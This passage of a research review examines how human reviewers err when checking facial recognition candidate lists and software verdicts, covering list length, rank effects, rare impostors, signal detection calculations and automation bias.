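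As a database grows, the best wrong candidate tends to resemble the probe more closely, but the right person's photograph doesn't match any better, so the gap between the two narrows. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues tested how this affects people in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). They searched databases of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 arrest photographs for the stranger most similar to a "culprit", and put that stranger in a six-photograph lineup. When the stranger came from a larger database, people acting as witnesses were more likely to make a wrong identification and were more confident in it. A reviewer can compare two photographs instead of relying on memory as a witness does, but has to reject the same kind of lookalike.

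Argueta and colleagues add that the number of people in the database from the same demographic group as the person in the probe matters most. This may explain why participants in the passport study were right more often on lists for non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than for Caucasian ones (48.1%), the reverse of the usual other-race effect. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more potential lookalikes for Caucasian applicants. White and colleagues made this comparison only after the experiment and call the explanation uncertain. The result still shows why an agency can't assume that its reviewers will find every group equally hard, or that the hardest group will be the one they know least. Newer software can return even closer lookalikes.

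### How small errors add up

Even if each candidate were no harder to judge than a face in an ordinary pair, a list would produce more mistakes because it gives the reviewer more opportunities to make one. Suppose a reviewer has a probability p of wrongly accepting any one stranger. If the errors are independent, the probability of accepting at least one stranger on a target-absent list of n candidates is:

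1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% risk per candidate, the reviewer correctly rejects all eight with a probability of 0.95⁸, or 0.66, which leaves a 34% chance of a wrong acceptance. If the risk per candidate is 10%, the chance for the list is 57%. Longer lists quickly make matters worse:

| Risk per candidate | 8 candidates | 50 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 34% | 92% | 99% |
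| 10% | 57% | over 99% | over 99% |

By the same formula, accepting a stranger on half of all eight-candidate lists corresponds to a risk of roughly 8% per candidate. In the Sydney photograph test, officers and students together accepted 10.6% of non-mated pairs, so the officers who read the lists may have been no worse at judging each face than the participants in that test. Someone who correctly rejects more than nine strangers in ten can still get half of the target-absent lists wrong.

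But real errors are not independent, because some reviewers accept matches more readily than others and some applicants have more lookalikes. Errors concentrated among certain reviewers or applicants affect fewer lists. If half the reviewers never accepted a stranger and the other half accepted 10% of strangers, the average risk per candidate would still be 5%, but the average risk for an eight-candidate list would be 28% instead of 34%. The risk is also smaller for candidates lower on a ranked list, who look less like the probe, so the figures for 50 and 100 candidates are probably too high.

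Comparing candidates with each other can lead to false matches, because one of the eight will always look most like the applicant, even if the applicant isn't on the list. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave about 150 online participants two simulated police searches with three candidates each, none of whom was the culprit. In one search 74% of participants picked somebody, and in the other 57% did. People in an earlier trial had rated most of these candidates as at most moderately similar to the culprit. The lists also showed scores or personal details, which may have encouraged some choices, but three mediocre likenesses were evidently enough to produce errors in most cases.

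### Longer lists

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested the effect of list length using lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates, first with inexperienced reviewers and then with experienced ones. According to Argueta and colleagues, the experienced reviewers were face examiners employed by the Australian government. With 100 candidates, both groups found fewer targets, accepted more strangers as matches, took longer and felt less confident.

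The formula above predicts the extra false acceptances but not the drop in targets found. Response times suggest a reason for the drop. Accurate answers tended to come quickly, while reviewers whose search had failed seem to have ended up guessing. On a longer list, reviewers have more faces to check before they reach the target, and more strangers to guess from if they overlook it. A slow answer may therefore be a warning sign rather than evidence of care, although forensic examiners, whose method is slow, are an exception.

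In the visual search experiments reported in *Search templates that incorporate within-face variation improve visual search for faces*, performance also fell steeply as the researchers added distractor faces. Accuracy dropped much more when participants searched for an unfamiliar face than for a familiar one.

Police candidate lists can be longer than 50 or 100 faces. The Michigan State Police analyst in the Robert Williams case had two lists of 243 candidates. Few reviewers are likely to compare every face on a list that long with the probe as carefully as they would compare a single pair.

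### Position and rank

A ranked list also gives reviewers a reason to expect the match near the top. White and colleagues placed the candidates in random positions, so rank played no part in their participants' errors. The most detailed evidence on rank comes from fingerprint examination, where software also searches a database and returns a list to a human examiner. Dror and Wertheim (2011) reported three experiments on such lists in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. They and their colleagues published findings from the project in a 2012 journal article.

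In the first experiment, 23 qualified examiners each received 160 lists as part of their normal work, without knowing they were in a study. Each list had 10 or 20 candidates for a fingerprint of medium or low quality. The researchers placed the matching print at the top, near the top, near the bottom or in last place, or left it out. Examiners had to give a separate verdict on every candidate, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

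Examiners spent longest on the matching print when it was in first place. Overall, they failed to identify between 26% and 31% of the matching prints at each position, and the differences between positions were not significant. When they worked quickly, however, they were more likely to miss a match that was not at the top.

False identifications were rare but clustered in the first two places on the list. Of the 49, 37 may have been slips such as a double click, because the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list. The other 12 showed the same pattern. Dror and Wertheim attribute this to position rather than likeness, because some of these errors occurred when the real match was further down the list. That is not conclusive, because the first non-matching prints were also the ones the software rated most similar, and a poor-quality mark can look more like a stranger's print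 than its owner's.

Their second experiment is more persuasive because they shuffled the prints on some lists while leaving the displayed scores in order. False identifications again came mostly from the top of the list. But there were only 31, and the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists, so the size of any effect of position alone is uncertain.

Fingerprint results also can't be transferred directly to faces. The 12 clear errors in the fingerprint study were about 0.02% of comparisons, compared with an estimated 8% per candidate in the passport study. The fingerprint database held only about 3,000 people's prints, so it contained few close lookalikes. List length didn't affect the number of missed matches either, perhaps because 10 and 20 candidates are both manageable, or because the examiners could not stop before the end of the list.

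There is less evidence about rank in face searches. In *SleuthTalk* (2026), users of a historical photograph website shortlisted people from many positions in the search results, and one reported looking at as many photographs as possible. The analyst in the Williams case chose the ninth candidate. So reviewers do look past the first few faces, at least when they have time, but this does not show that they examine the later ones as closely.

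### What designers could change

Shortening the list is the change with the best support, but it has a cost. The system finds a person only if the software puts them on the list and the reviewer then picks them:

share of people found = share the software lists × share of those the reviewer picks

Suppose a list of eight contains the right person in 90% of searches and reviewers pick that person in half of those searches. Together, the software and reviewers find the right person in 45% of all searches. If a list of 50 contained the right person in 97% of searches but reviewers picked that person in only 45% of those, the overall rate would be 44%, and there would be more false acceptances. A long list can add less when the software is better. With a poor probe image, the right person may rank far down, and an agency may have reason to use a longer list. It should then test its reviewers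 on lists of that length.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend that the most cautious systems hide the software's scores and shuffle the candidates, as some fingerprint specialists have proposed. Hiding the ranks makes a reviewer's choice more independent of the software, but it also removes information that is often right, since accurate software usually puts the true match first. Dror and Wertheim thought it too early to recommend random order. Examiners missed more matches on shuffled lists in their second experiment, but not in their third. In both experiments, the shuffled lists looked like normal rankings, with scores attached to the wrong prints, so neither tested a list that examiners knew was shuffled.

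Shuffling a list of eight candidates should do little harm, since a reviewer can look properly at every face, but shuffling a list of 100 could leave the best candidate among dozens of poor ones. Stewart and Kukucka also describe a compromise in which the system shows its scores only after the reviewer has recorded a decision, and documents any later change.

Other changes would make reviewers less inclined to choose the closest candidate when none is the right person. Stewart and Kukucka suggest reminding reviewers that the person may not be on the list and showing the candidates one at a time. Both ideas come from research on eyewitness lineups, so they should be tested on reviewers who can see the probe as they compare faces. Asking for a separate decision on each candidate, as in the fingerprint study, would at least stop reviewers from ending the search at the first good likeness.

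Showing reviewers several photographs of the applicant might also help. In the visual search experiments, people found a face faster and more accurately after seeing four pictures of the person than after seeing a single image averaged from 19 pictures. A passport office often has earlier photographs under the applicant's own name, although a fraudulent applicant may have supplied those as well.

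Agencies could also use the lists to measure their reviewers' errors. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding faces of people who cannot be the culprit, such as people who died before the crime. If a reviewer picks one, the agency can detect the mistake without anyone being harmed, though each added face makes the list longer. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into officers' daily work, which would show how many they miss. Agencies can also use similar lists to select staff. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes a set of tests given to Australian police officers that included the eight-face test.

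## When impostors or true matches are rare

In the passport study, half the candidate lists contained the applicant, and in most face matching tests about half the pairs show the same person. Reviewers at work rarely see such a balance. Almost every traveller at a border carries their own passport, so an officer may check hundreds or thousands of people before encountering an impostor. A police reviewer may instead see mostly candidates who are not the person being searched for.

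Psychologists have long known that people often miss targets with low prevalence, meaning those that appear in a small share of cases. In radiology, for example, only 3% of mammograms show a tumour, and this low prevalence can raise the share of tumours missed to 30%, according to Boudry and colleagues in the *Journal of Cognition*. Researchers disagree about how far this low-prevalence effect applies to faces.

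### Rare impostors among mock driving licences

Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger reported a large effect in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (2014). They took uncontrolled photographs of students at Arizona State University and put the students' official ID photographs into mock driving licences, according to The State Press' *study shows security agents cannot match faces to pictures* (2014). Each person's two photographs were taken a year and a half apart on average. Participants saw a face beside a licence and decided whether both showed the same person. Half the licences were false in one condition and 10% in the other. Participants learned when they made a mistake.

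Papesh wrote in Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?* that participants accepted 45% of false licences when these were rare. Later papers report that participants accepted 20% or 25% when false and genuine licences were equally common, so rarity roughly doubled the share of impostors who got through.

Papesh and Goldinger then tried to reduce the errors. In one experiment participants could change their answers, in another they had to say how certain they were of each decision, and they could also look at some pairs again. They still missed many of the rare impostors.

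Being able to correct an answer only helps people who realise they have pressed the wrong key. Papesh and Goldinger's participants seem to have believed that the lookalike was the licence holder, so they would give the same answer again. Fleck and Mitroff had given some reason to expect corrections to help when they reported in 2007 that people who search for rare targets seldom miss them if they can correct their answers.

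### Why some studies found no effect

In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell (2010) found that people detected mismatches equally well whether these made up 2% or 50% of the face pairs. The result held when participants could view all the faces repeatedly and when they had little time. Bindemann and his colleagues concluded that the rarity of impostors does not impair passport control.

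Their design may have hidden an effect, as Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) point out in *You shall not pass*. Everyone judged 50 pairs, and the researchers compared answers to the last pair, which was always a mismatch. By then, one group had seen 24 mismatches and the other had seen none. The two people in the last pair looked much more alike than those in the earlier mismatches, with an average similarity rating of 0.56 compared with 0.20. Participants who had seen 24 easy mismatches may have come to expect impostors to look obviously different. In several versions of the experiment, they did worse on the last pair than the group that had seen none.

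Bindemann and his colleagues also used photographs taken on the same day and gave no feedback. Two same-day pictures of one person look so similar that a mismatch stands out, and participants who aren't told the right answers may not notice that mismatches are rare.

Weatherford and colleagues tested both possibilities. In their first experiment, 91 students judged pairs of same-day photographs, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were mismatches, and were told when they were wrong. When matches or mismatches were rare, the students' d′ did not change, but they favoured the more common answer. The next two experiments used photographs taken months or years apart, with mismatch rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. With these more realistic pictures, d′ also fell when mismatches were rare.

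Feedback made the effect larger. Papesh, Heisick and Warner had argued in 2018 that the effect occurs only with feedback, and the second experiment by Weatherford and colleagues found no effect without it. In their third experiment, which used casual photographs, the criterion shifted even in the group without feedback. These comparisons are imprecise because each experiment divided about 85 students among nine conditions, and students in the rare-mismatch conditions saw only ten mismatches each.

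People's expectations about how often mismatches will occur also seem to matter. Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, gave participants 50 pairs in which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatches, and used pilot data to make the sets equally difficult. In the first experiment, they did not tell participants the proportions. Unexpectedly, people of ordinary face-recognition ability were more accurate on the 10% and 90% sets than on the 50% set. In the second experiment, they told 841 people the proportions, and the usual low-prevalence effects appeared. But these people were better with faces than the ordinary participants in the first experiment, so the information may not explain the whole difference.

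The most recent null result is weak evidence. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had 78 people judge pairs of faces with advice from face recognition software. Participants received no feedback and did not know how many mismatches to expect. They were not significantly less accurate when mismatches made up 10% or 5% of pairs instead of half, though they leaned towards answering "same". At 5%, each person saw only two mismatches, and the software gave wrong advice on one of them. At 10%, the extra difficulty with mismatches was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

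The experiments show fairly consistently that people lean towards the common answer once they know or can work out which it is. Whether they also become worse at telling faces apart seems to depend on the photographs. Border officers know that impostors are rare and compare travellers with pictures that may be years old, so their situation is closer to the experiments that found an effect than to those that did not. Experience is unlikely to protect them, since Weatherford and colleagues found in a 2021 study that security professionals also failed to detect rare false documents.

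### Criterion, attention or habit

Reviewers could miss rare impostors for three reasons. They may lower their criterion, accepting a weaker likeness as "same". They may pay less attention, stopping once they have found a few similar features and overlooking the differences. Or they may sometimes press "same" out of habit, without really judging the pair.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of mated and 20% of non-mated pairs when the two are equally common, and accepts 45% of non-mated pairs when they are rare. Each explanation predicts a different result for the mated pairs, and therefore for d′ and c:

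| Explanation | Mated pairs accepted | Non-mated pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Lower criterion only | 94% | 45% | 1.68 | −0.72 |
| Overlooks differences only | 80% | 45% | 0.97 | −0.36 |
| Presses "same" by habit on 31% of pairs | 86% | 45% | 1.22 | −0.48 |

A pure shift of criterion, unlike inattention, reduces how often the reviewer wrongly rejects genuine people. The first experiment by Weatherford and colleagues fits a shift of criterion alone, but d′ fell in the other two, which suggests that participants also used less of the information in the pictures. *Understanding face matching* reports a similar pattern over long sessions, in which people get worse at mismatches but stay about as accurate on matches.

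Habit and inattention both lower d′ and make c negative, so they are hard to tell apart from these measures. Letting participants correct their answers can help distinguish them, because someone who notices a habitual keypress can take it back. Errors persisted in Papesh and Goldinger's study despite this option, which counts against habit as the main cause. Response times are harder to interpret. According to Davis and colleagues, participants in that study answered faster when they missed an impostor than when they caught one. This suggests less scrutiny, but a reviewer with a low criterion could also answer "same" quickly because a modest likeness is enough.

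### The same reviewer at a border and in a police search

How much a reviewer's "same" is worth depends on prevalence as well as skill. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of mated pairs and 10% of non-mated pairs. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a pair she accepts really shows one person:

odds after acceptance = odds beforehand × (0.90 ÷ 0.10) = odds beforehand × 9

Suppose 10,000 travellers reach a reviewer's desk at a border and ten are impostors. This rate is invented, but Weatherford and colleagues guess that the real one is below 1%. If she judges 90% of each group correctly, she accepts 8,991 genuine travellers and one impostor, and she challenges nine impostors and 999 genuine travellers. More than 99% of her challenges are mistaken. The odds that a traveller is genuine are 999 to 1 before she checks him and 8,991 to 1 after she accepts him.

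No airport would tolerate that for long, so she would probably start to accept weaker likenesses. If she lowered her criterion until she missed 45% of impostors, with d′ unchanged at 2.56, she would challenge only about 74 genuine travellers, but an average of 4.5 of the ten impostors would get through instead of one.

Now suppose she works for the police and compares the probe with the leading candidate from each of 1,000 searches. The candidate is the offender in 100 searches and a stranger in the other 900, perhaps because the offender is not in the database. She accepts 90 of the offenders and 90 of the strangers, so half the people she names are innocent of the crime. If the leading candidate were the offender in only 10 of the 1,000 searches, she would accept nine offenders and 99 strangers, and 92% of her matches would be wrong.

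The reviewer is equally accurate in both jobs. The matches she accepts at the border are almost always right because nearly every traveller is genuine, but those she accepts in the police search are unreliable because most candidates are the wrong person. Results in real police searches are probably worse, because the wrong candidates closely resemble the person sought and she may have to judge a list of them.

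The low-prevalence effect could make police reviewers more cautious about declaring a match. Participants in the experiments by Weatherford and colleagues made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, so reviewers who know that matches are rare should lean towards answering "different". They would then accuse fewer innocent people but miss more offenders. Operators of live facial recognition may learn that matches are rare from the many false alerts they dismiss. A reviewer who assumes that the software has usually found the right person will lean towards "same", like a border officer who rarely sees impostors. Agencies could tell reviewers how often past searches failed to find the right person, since people in the second experiment by Davis and colleagues seem to have used such information.

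### Feedback, rest and inserted test cases

When mismatches are rare, giving reviewers feedback can lead them to miss more impostors. Nearly all the pairs a reviewer gets feedback on are matches, so she mainly learns that "same" is usually the right answer. Weatherford and colleagues found that feedback improved performance on the common kind of pair but worsened it on the rare kind.

Rest does not seem to prevent accuracy from falling over long sessions. Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015), in *Face matching in a long task*, found that neither enforced breaks nor moving between desks kept people accurate. Guidance on internal facial features is more promising. In the first experiment by Davis and colleagues, participants who had this guidance were more accurate at every level of prevalence, but this does not show that guidance removes the low-prevalence effect.

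Agencies can also insert test cases into ordinary work, for example by sending a colleague to the desk with somebody else's passport. Weatherford and colleagues mention such random checks as one source of feedback for screeners. The checks reveal when a screener misses a test impostor, but they can hardly make impostors common. If one traveller in 1,000 were a real impostor, an agency would need to add about 110 test impostors per 1,000 travellers to raise the rate to 10%. Even at that rate, participants in Papesh and Goldinger's study missed 45% of impostors.

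Inserted cases are more useful for measuring how many impostors officers miss. With 50 inserted cases, an agency could estimate a 45% miss rate to within about 14 percentage points. The test impostors should closely resemble the passport holders. If Weatherford and colleagues are right about the 2010 experiments, easy test cases could lead officers to expect obvious differences and make them more likely to miss a good lookalike. A police unit could do the equivalent by inserting searches for people known not to be in the database and counting how often reviewers pick somebody.

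### Software assistance with rare mismatches

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) tested whether accurate software would help people spot rare mismatches. Londoners recruited online judged 160 pairs of male faces, chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Sixteen pairs were mismatches, and the researchers told participants to expect about 10% to be. Participants rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw the software's output and rated the pair again. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only the verdict, "match" or "mismatch".

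The software was right on all 160 pairs, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Both groups' d′ improved by about the same amount, but nobody got every pair right, because participants often overruled the software. Their stated trust in AI was unrelated to how much they improved.

The two groups differed in their criterion, as participants who saw verdicts leaned more strongly towards "same" than those who saw scores, even in the ratings they gave before the software's output appeared. This difference was already present in the first 40 pairs. Participants who saw scores changed their ratings less when a score was close to the threshold, while those who saw verdicts moved about as far towards the software's answer on every pair. The verdict group was therefore overconfident about the pairs whose scores were closest to the threshold. Mueller and colleagues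 recommend always showing reviewers the score.

The verdicts may not have caused the bias. In a further experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs without help, and their criterion did not differ significantly from the verdict group's. They leaned towards "same" more than the score group did. The scores may therefore have reduced a bias that rare mismatches produce anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the unaided group had already seen every pair once, to rate its similarity. Since the software made no mistakes, the study cannot show whether scores would help reviewers reject a false match.

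## How an algorithm's verdict changes the reviewer's judgment

Face recognition software makes mistakes, and the reviewer who is supposed to notice them usually sees the software's answer before or while comparing the faces. A wrong answer can therefore influence the reviewer's judgment.

Fysh and Bindemann tested how an algorithm's verdict affects people's judgment in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018). According to Carragher and Hancock, each pair of faces came with a label from an invented recognition system. The label was correct on 60% of trials, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on 20%. Participants were more accurate when the label was correct than when it was wrong or unresolved. Fysh and Bindemann did not measure the same people's accuracy without the labels, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from correct labels helping and how much from wrong ones doing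 harm.

Kokje and colleagues report that participants told to disregard the labels were still more accurate when the labels were correct, so they must have taken them into account. After a round in which every label was correct and participants received feedback on their answers, they relied on the labels more and made more errors when wrong ones appeared.

Fysh and Bindemann suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces. Another possibility is that people look at the faces just as carefully but need less likeness to judge them a match when the label is "same".

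### Labels that carried no information

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, compared the two explanations. They gave a paper questionnaire to 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who misjudged pictures of celebrities. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs of strangers' faces from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person), with no time limit. One group saw only the faces. The other two also saw a label on every page, either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one. The researchers told one of these groups that the labels came from a computer and the other that they came from a person.

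For each pair, half of the volunteers in a group saw the label "same" and the other half saw "different". The labels were therefore right exactly half the time, and a volunteer who knew this would have ignored them.

The labels influenced the volunteers' decisions. Volunteers accepted 72% of mated pairs and 25% of non-mated pairs when the label was "same", compared with 66% and 17% when it was "different". Labels from a person had almost the same influence as labels from a computer, although 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify somebody, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. People's stated trust in a source may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

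On average, the label changed the rating of a pair by a modest 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, a change that was statistically significant for six of the 12 pairs. Howard and colleagues describe the change as a full step, which is true only around the midpoint, where a label could turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain". The study may understate the influence of real software because its labels were right half the time, and people tend to rely less on an aid that is often wrong.

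### Less attention or a different criterion

As with rare impostors, d′ and c help distinguish reduced attention from a shifted criterion. Without labels, the volunteers had a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 0.16. If labels distracted them from the faces, d′ would fall regardless of the label, and they would accept fewer mated pairs and more non-mated ones. If labels shifted their criterion, they would accept more pairs of both kinds after "same" and fewer of both kinds after "different".

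The table compares the results with the bell-curve model's predictions in each case. The distraction row shows the prediction if d′ falls to 1.00, and the criterion row shows the prediction if c moves by 0.11 in the direction of the label.

| | Mated pairs accepted, "same" label | Mated pairs accepted, "different" label | Non-mated pairs accepted, "same" label | Non-mated pairs accepted, "different" label |
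|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 72% | 66% | 25% | 17% |
| Predicted by a shifted criterion | 74% | 66% | 23% | 17% |
| Predicted by distraction | 63% | 63% | 25% | 25% |

The results fit a shifted criterion much better. The volunteers' criterion, c, was 0.05 after "same" and 0.27 after "different", and their sensitivity, d′, was 1.24 and 1.38. Howard and colleagues conclude that labels did not reduce people's ability to tell the faces apart. That is slightly too firm for the "same" labels, because the published confidence intervals imply that d′ after such a label could have been up to 0.36 lower than without one, or no lower.

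The distinction affects how an agency can address the problem. A better screen layout might help a distracted reviewer, but a reviewer whose criterion has shifted is already looking at the faces. Urging him to look harder would not change how much likeness he needs to see before he agrees with the software.

Labels seem to influence reviewers more when the faces provide less information. Barragan, Howard and colleagues reported in 2022 that algorithm decisions swayed people's judgments more when the faces were masked.

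### How much a reviewer should defer to good software

Any shift towards a worthless label is a mistake, but a reviewer with accurate software should shift her criterion. Signal detection theory gives the best size for the shift. Let L be how many times more often the software answers "same" for mated pairs than for non-mated pairs. If both kinds of pair are equally common and the software makes the two kinds of error equally often, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is:

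c = −ln(L) ÷ d′ after a "same" result

c = +ln(L) ÷ d′ after a "different" result

Suppose the software answers "same" for 39 of 42 mated pairs and three of 42 non-mated pairs. L is then 13, and the software is right on 92.9% of pairs. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.70, which is typical of untrained people on difficult pairs, should set her criterion at about −1.5 after "same" and +1.5 after "different". She would then correct a quarter of the software's errors and be right on 93.8% of pairs, only about one percentage point more than the software.

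With software that is right on 97.6% of pairs, a reviewer of similar ability who followed the formula would correct about 8% of its errors and raise accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the pairs the software gets wrong are no harder for people than other pairs. Carragher and Hancock found that people and a real algorithm tended to do poorly on the same pairs, especially those showing the same person.

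An average reviewer who wants as many correct answers as possible should therefore agree with good software almost every time, which makes her nearly useless as a check on it. If she disagrees more often, she will catch more of its errors but also overturn more of its correct results. This tradeoff is smaller for more skilled reviewers. By the same calculation, someone with a d′ of 3, who gets about 93% of pairs right without help, could correct three quarters of the errors made by the system with 92.9% accuracy and reach 97.3% accuracy.

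### Aided people compared with the software alone

Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments to measure how people use software of known accuracy. British adults recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with a simulated system's answer on the screen. The researchers based the system on a real algorithm but added errors, because the algorithm had judged all 168 pairs correctly. In the first four experiments, they put the errors on the pairs whose scores were closest to the algorithm's threshold. Between 38 and 53 people used each version of the system.

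| What participants saw | System alone | People before help | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Verdict, accuracy known | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Verdict, accuracy not known | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Verdict of a poor system, accuracy known | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Verdict of a poor system, accuracy not known | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
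| Verdict, wrong only on pairs that are easy for people | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Verdict, wrong only on pairs that are hard for people | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

The good systems raised people's accuracy by about seven to ten percentage points, but people would have scored another seven to 14 points higher if they had copied all of the system's answers. In the first experiment, they knew that the system would be right on 97.6% of the 84 pairs. Each person still made about 14 errors while the system made two, so at least 12 of the 14 came from overruling a correct answer.

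Participants also did not reliably correct the system's two wrong answers. When the system was wrong, their accuracy was five percentage points lower on mated pairs and 15 points lower on non-mated pairs than that of people who judged the same pairs without help. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because only four pairs ever had a wrong verdict in this experiment.

In the last experiment, one version of the system was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people judged correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock expected participants to correct these obvious mistakes and outperform the system. Instead, the wrong verdicts lowered participants' accuracy on these pairs, and their overall accuracy was well below the system's 90.5%. Many people evidently gave up a correct answer they would have reached on their own.

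The poor system did not change people's accuracy, whether or not they knew how poor it was. Carragher and Hancock take this as a sign that people can roughly judge a system's quality from its answers. But average accuracy could have stayed the same even if participants did not discount the poor system's verdicts. When a system is right only slightly more than half the time, a reviewer who shifts a little towards every verdict gains about as much accuracy on the correct ones as she loses on the wrong ones. For example, a reviewer who averages 74% would still average 74% if she moved c by 0.3 towards each verdict.

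### Relying too much and relying too little

The same reviewer can accept the software's errors and reject its correct results. Automation bias, or over-reliance, is the tendency to accept an output that the reviewer's own evidence should contradict. Under-reliance is the tendency to overrule a correct output. In the experiments with good systems, most of the extra errors came from under-reliance, but over-reliance defeats the purpose of having a reviewer.

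Reviewers who trust the software more can be more willing to accept its correct answers, but also its mistakes. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who trusted automation more gained more from the software's help. The study's 160 participants used a system that was right on 95% of pairs. Of the pairs it labelled wrongly, participants who said they trusted it judged 53% correctly, compared with 67% for those who did not. Without labels, both groups had been right on about 78% of such pairs. Only 30 people were in the distrustful group, so the size of the difference is imprecise, but its direction is as expected.

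To judge reviewers, an employer therefore needs separate figures for how often they correct the software's wrong results and how often they overturn its right ones. The employer cannot judge them by how much the software improves their accuracy, because a reviewer who agreed with every result would show a large improvement without correcting any errors.

The kind of reliance staff develop probably depends on which errors they see. Carragher and Hancock cite European requirements that automated border gates wrongly accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatches and wrongly reject fewer than 5% of true matches. In the earlier example of 10,000 travellers, ten of them impostors, gates that only just met these limits would send about 500 genuine travellers and nearly all ten impostors to an officer, so about 98% of the people sent would be genuine.

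An officer who checks the people a face recognition gate rejects learns that most of its rejections are wrong. Howard and colleagues warn that staff may get into the habit of explaining rejections away, for instance by blaming the light or an old photograph. The officer could then let through an impostor whom the software had correctly rejected. In a police search, the reviewer mainly sees people whom the software has proposed as matches, so the more obvious danger is that the reviewer will trust the software too much.

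### Scores and personal details next to a candidate

Many police systems show a score beside each candidate, and some show personal details such as earlier convictions. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effects of both in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Each of the two searches had three candidates, none of whom was the culprit. In the search for an armed robber, they randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

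Participants rated how much each candidate looked like the robber on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the same faces an average rating of 4.21 when the software's score was 98, 3.58 when it was 90 and 3.20 when it was 84. The scores changed how similar the faces seemed, or at least how similar people said they were. A reviewer's written note that two faces look alike may therefore partly repeat the software's score, and an investigator could easily mistake the note for separate evidence.

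In the other search, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes and recently been paroled, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the U.S. Coast Guard. Participants rated the parolee as looking most like the robber and most often picked him as the culprit. Stewart and Kukucka assigned these details at random too, so the faces cannot explain the result.

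Some of this information would be useful in a real investigation. A man who was in prison at the time almost certainly did not commit the robbery. But his imprisonment has no bearing on how much his face resembles the face in the picture. If it influences the reviewer's comparison and a detective then considers it as part of the case, it counts twice. Reviewers avoid this if they compare the faces without seeing such details, which the detective can still use afterwards.

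The experiment used only one set of three faces for each kind of information, so the effect could be larger or smaller with other faces. Participants also did badly on a memory check, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on six statements about the candidates. If the others barely noticed the scores and personal details, more attentive reviewers might be influenced more strongly. However, careless participants may also rely on simple cues that a conscientious reviewer would question.

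Similar effects occur outside face recognition. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which people judged an adult and a child to look more alike if they believed the two were related. That belief affected their ratings more than actual relatedness did.

### Telling reviewers how accurate or certain the software is

In experiments by Carragher and Hancock, people who knew the system's exact accuracy did not do significantly better than those who knew only that it was right on "most" trials. Kokje and colleagues tested the effect of the software's stated accuracy separately from its actual accuracy. Their 94 participants judged faces with the help of a real algorithm that was right on about 93% of pairs, while the screen gave its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown, depending on the block of trials.

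Participants did best when they had no figure, but the differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant. Their accuracy was 19.3% lower on pairs that the algorithm had judged wrongly. Automation bias may not explain all of that gap, since the algorithm's real mistakes probably involve faces that people also find difficult. Carragher and Hancock's comparison better isolates the effect of a wrong verdict because they had other people judge the same pairs without help.

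Some participants beat the algorithm, but this is weak evidence that people and software work well together. In the experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 30 of the 94 participants scored higher than the algorithm in the block without help, and 30, 31 or 40 did so with help, depending on the algorithm's stated accuracy. Many of the successful participants were probably already good enough at matching faces to find the test easy.

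Knowing an algorithm's overall accuracy does not let a reviewer identify which results are wrong. Similarity scores could help, because wrong results often have scores close to the threshold. In a later experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people either a verdict alone or a verdict with a similarity percentage. The percentage raised overall accuracy by only 1.13%. It helped when the verdict was right but not when it was wrong, and it made participants more certain of their answers. The scores of the wrong verdicts did cluster around the threshold, but participants did not make good use of this information.

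Carragher and Hancock also found no significant benefit from adding a score to the verdict, even though they told participants where the threshold was. Mueller and colleagues' results were somewhat more encouraging, since a score without a verdict swayed people less when it was close to the threshold. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score shown beside a verdict makes people more confident in that verdict, while a score shown alone leads them to weigh the evidence. This is plausible, but none of these experiments showed that scores alone help reviewers catch false matches.

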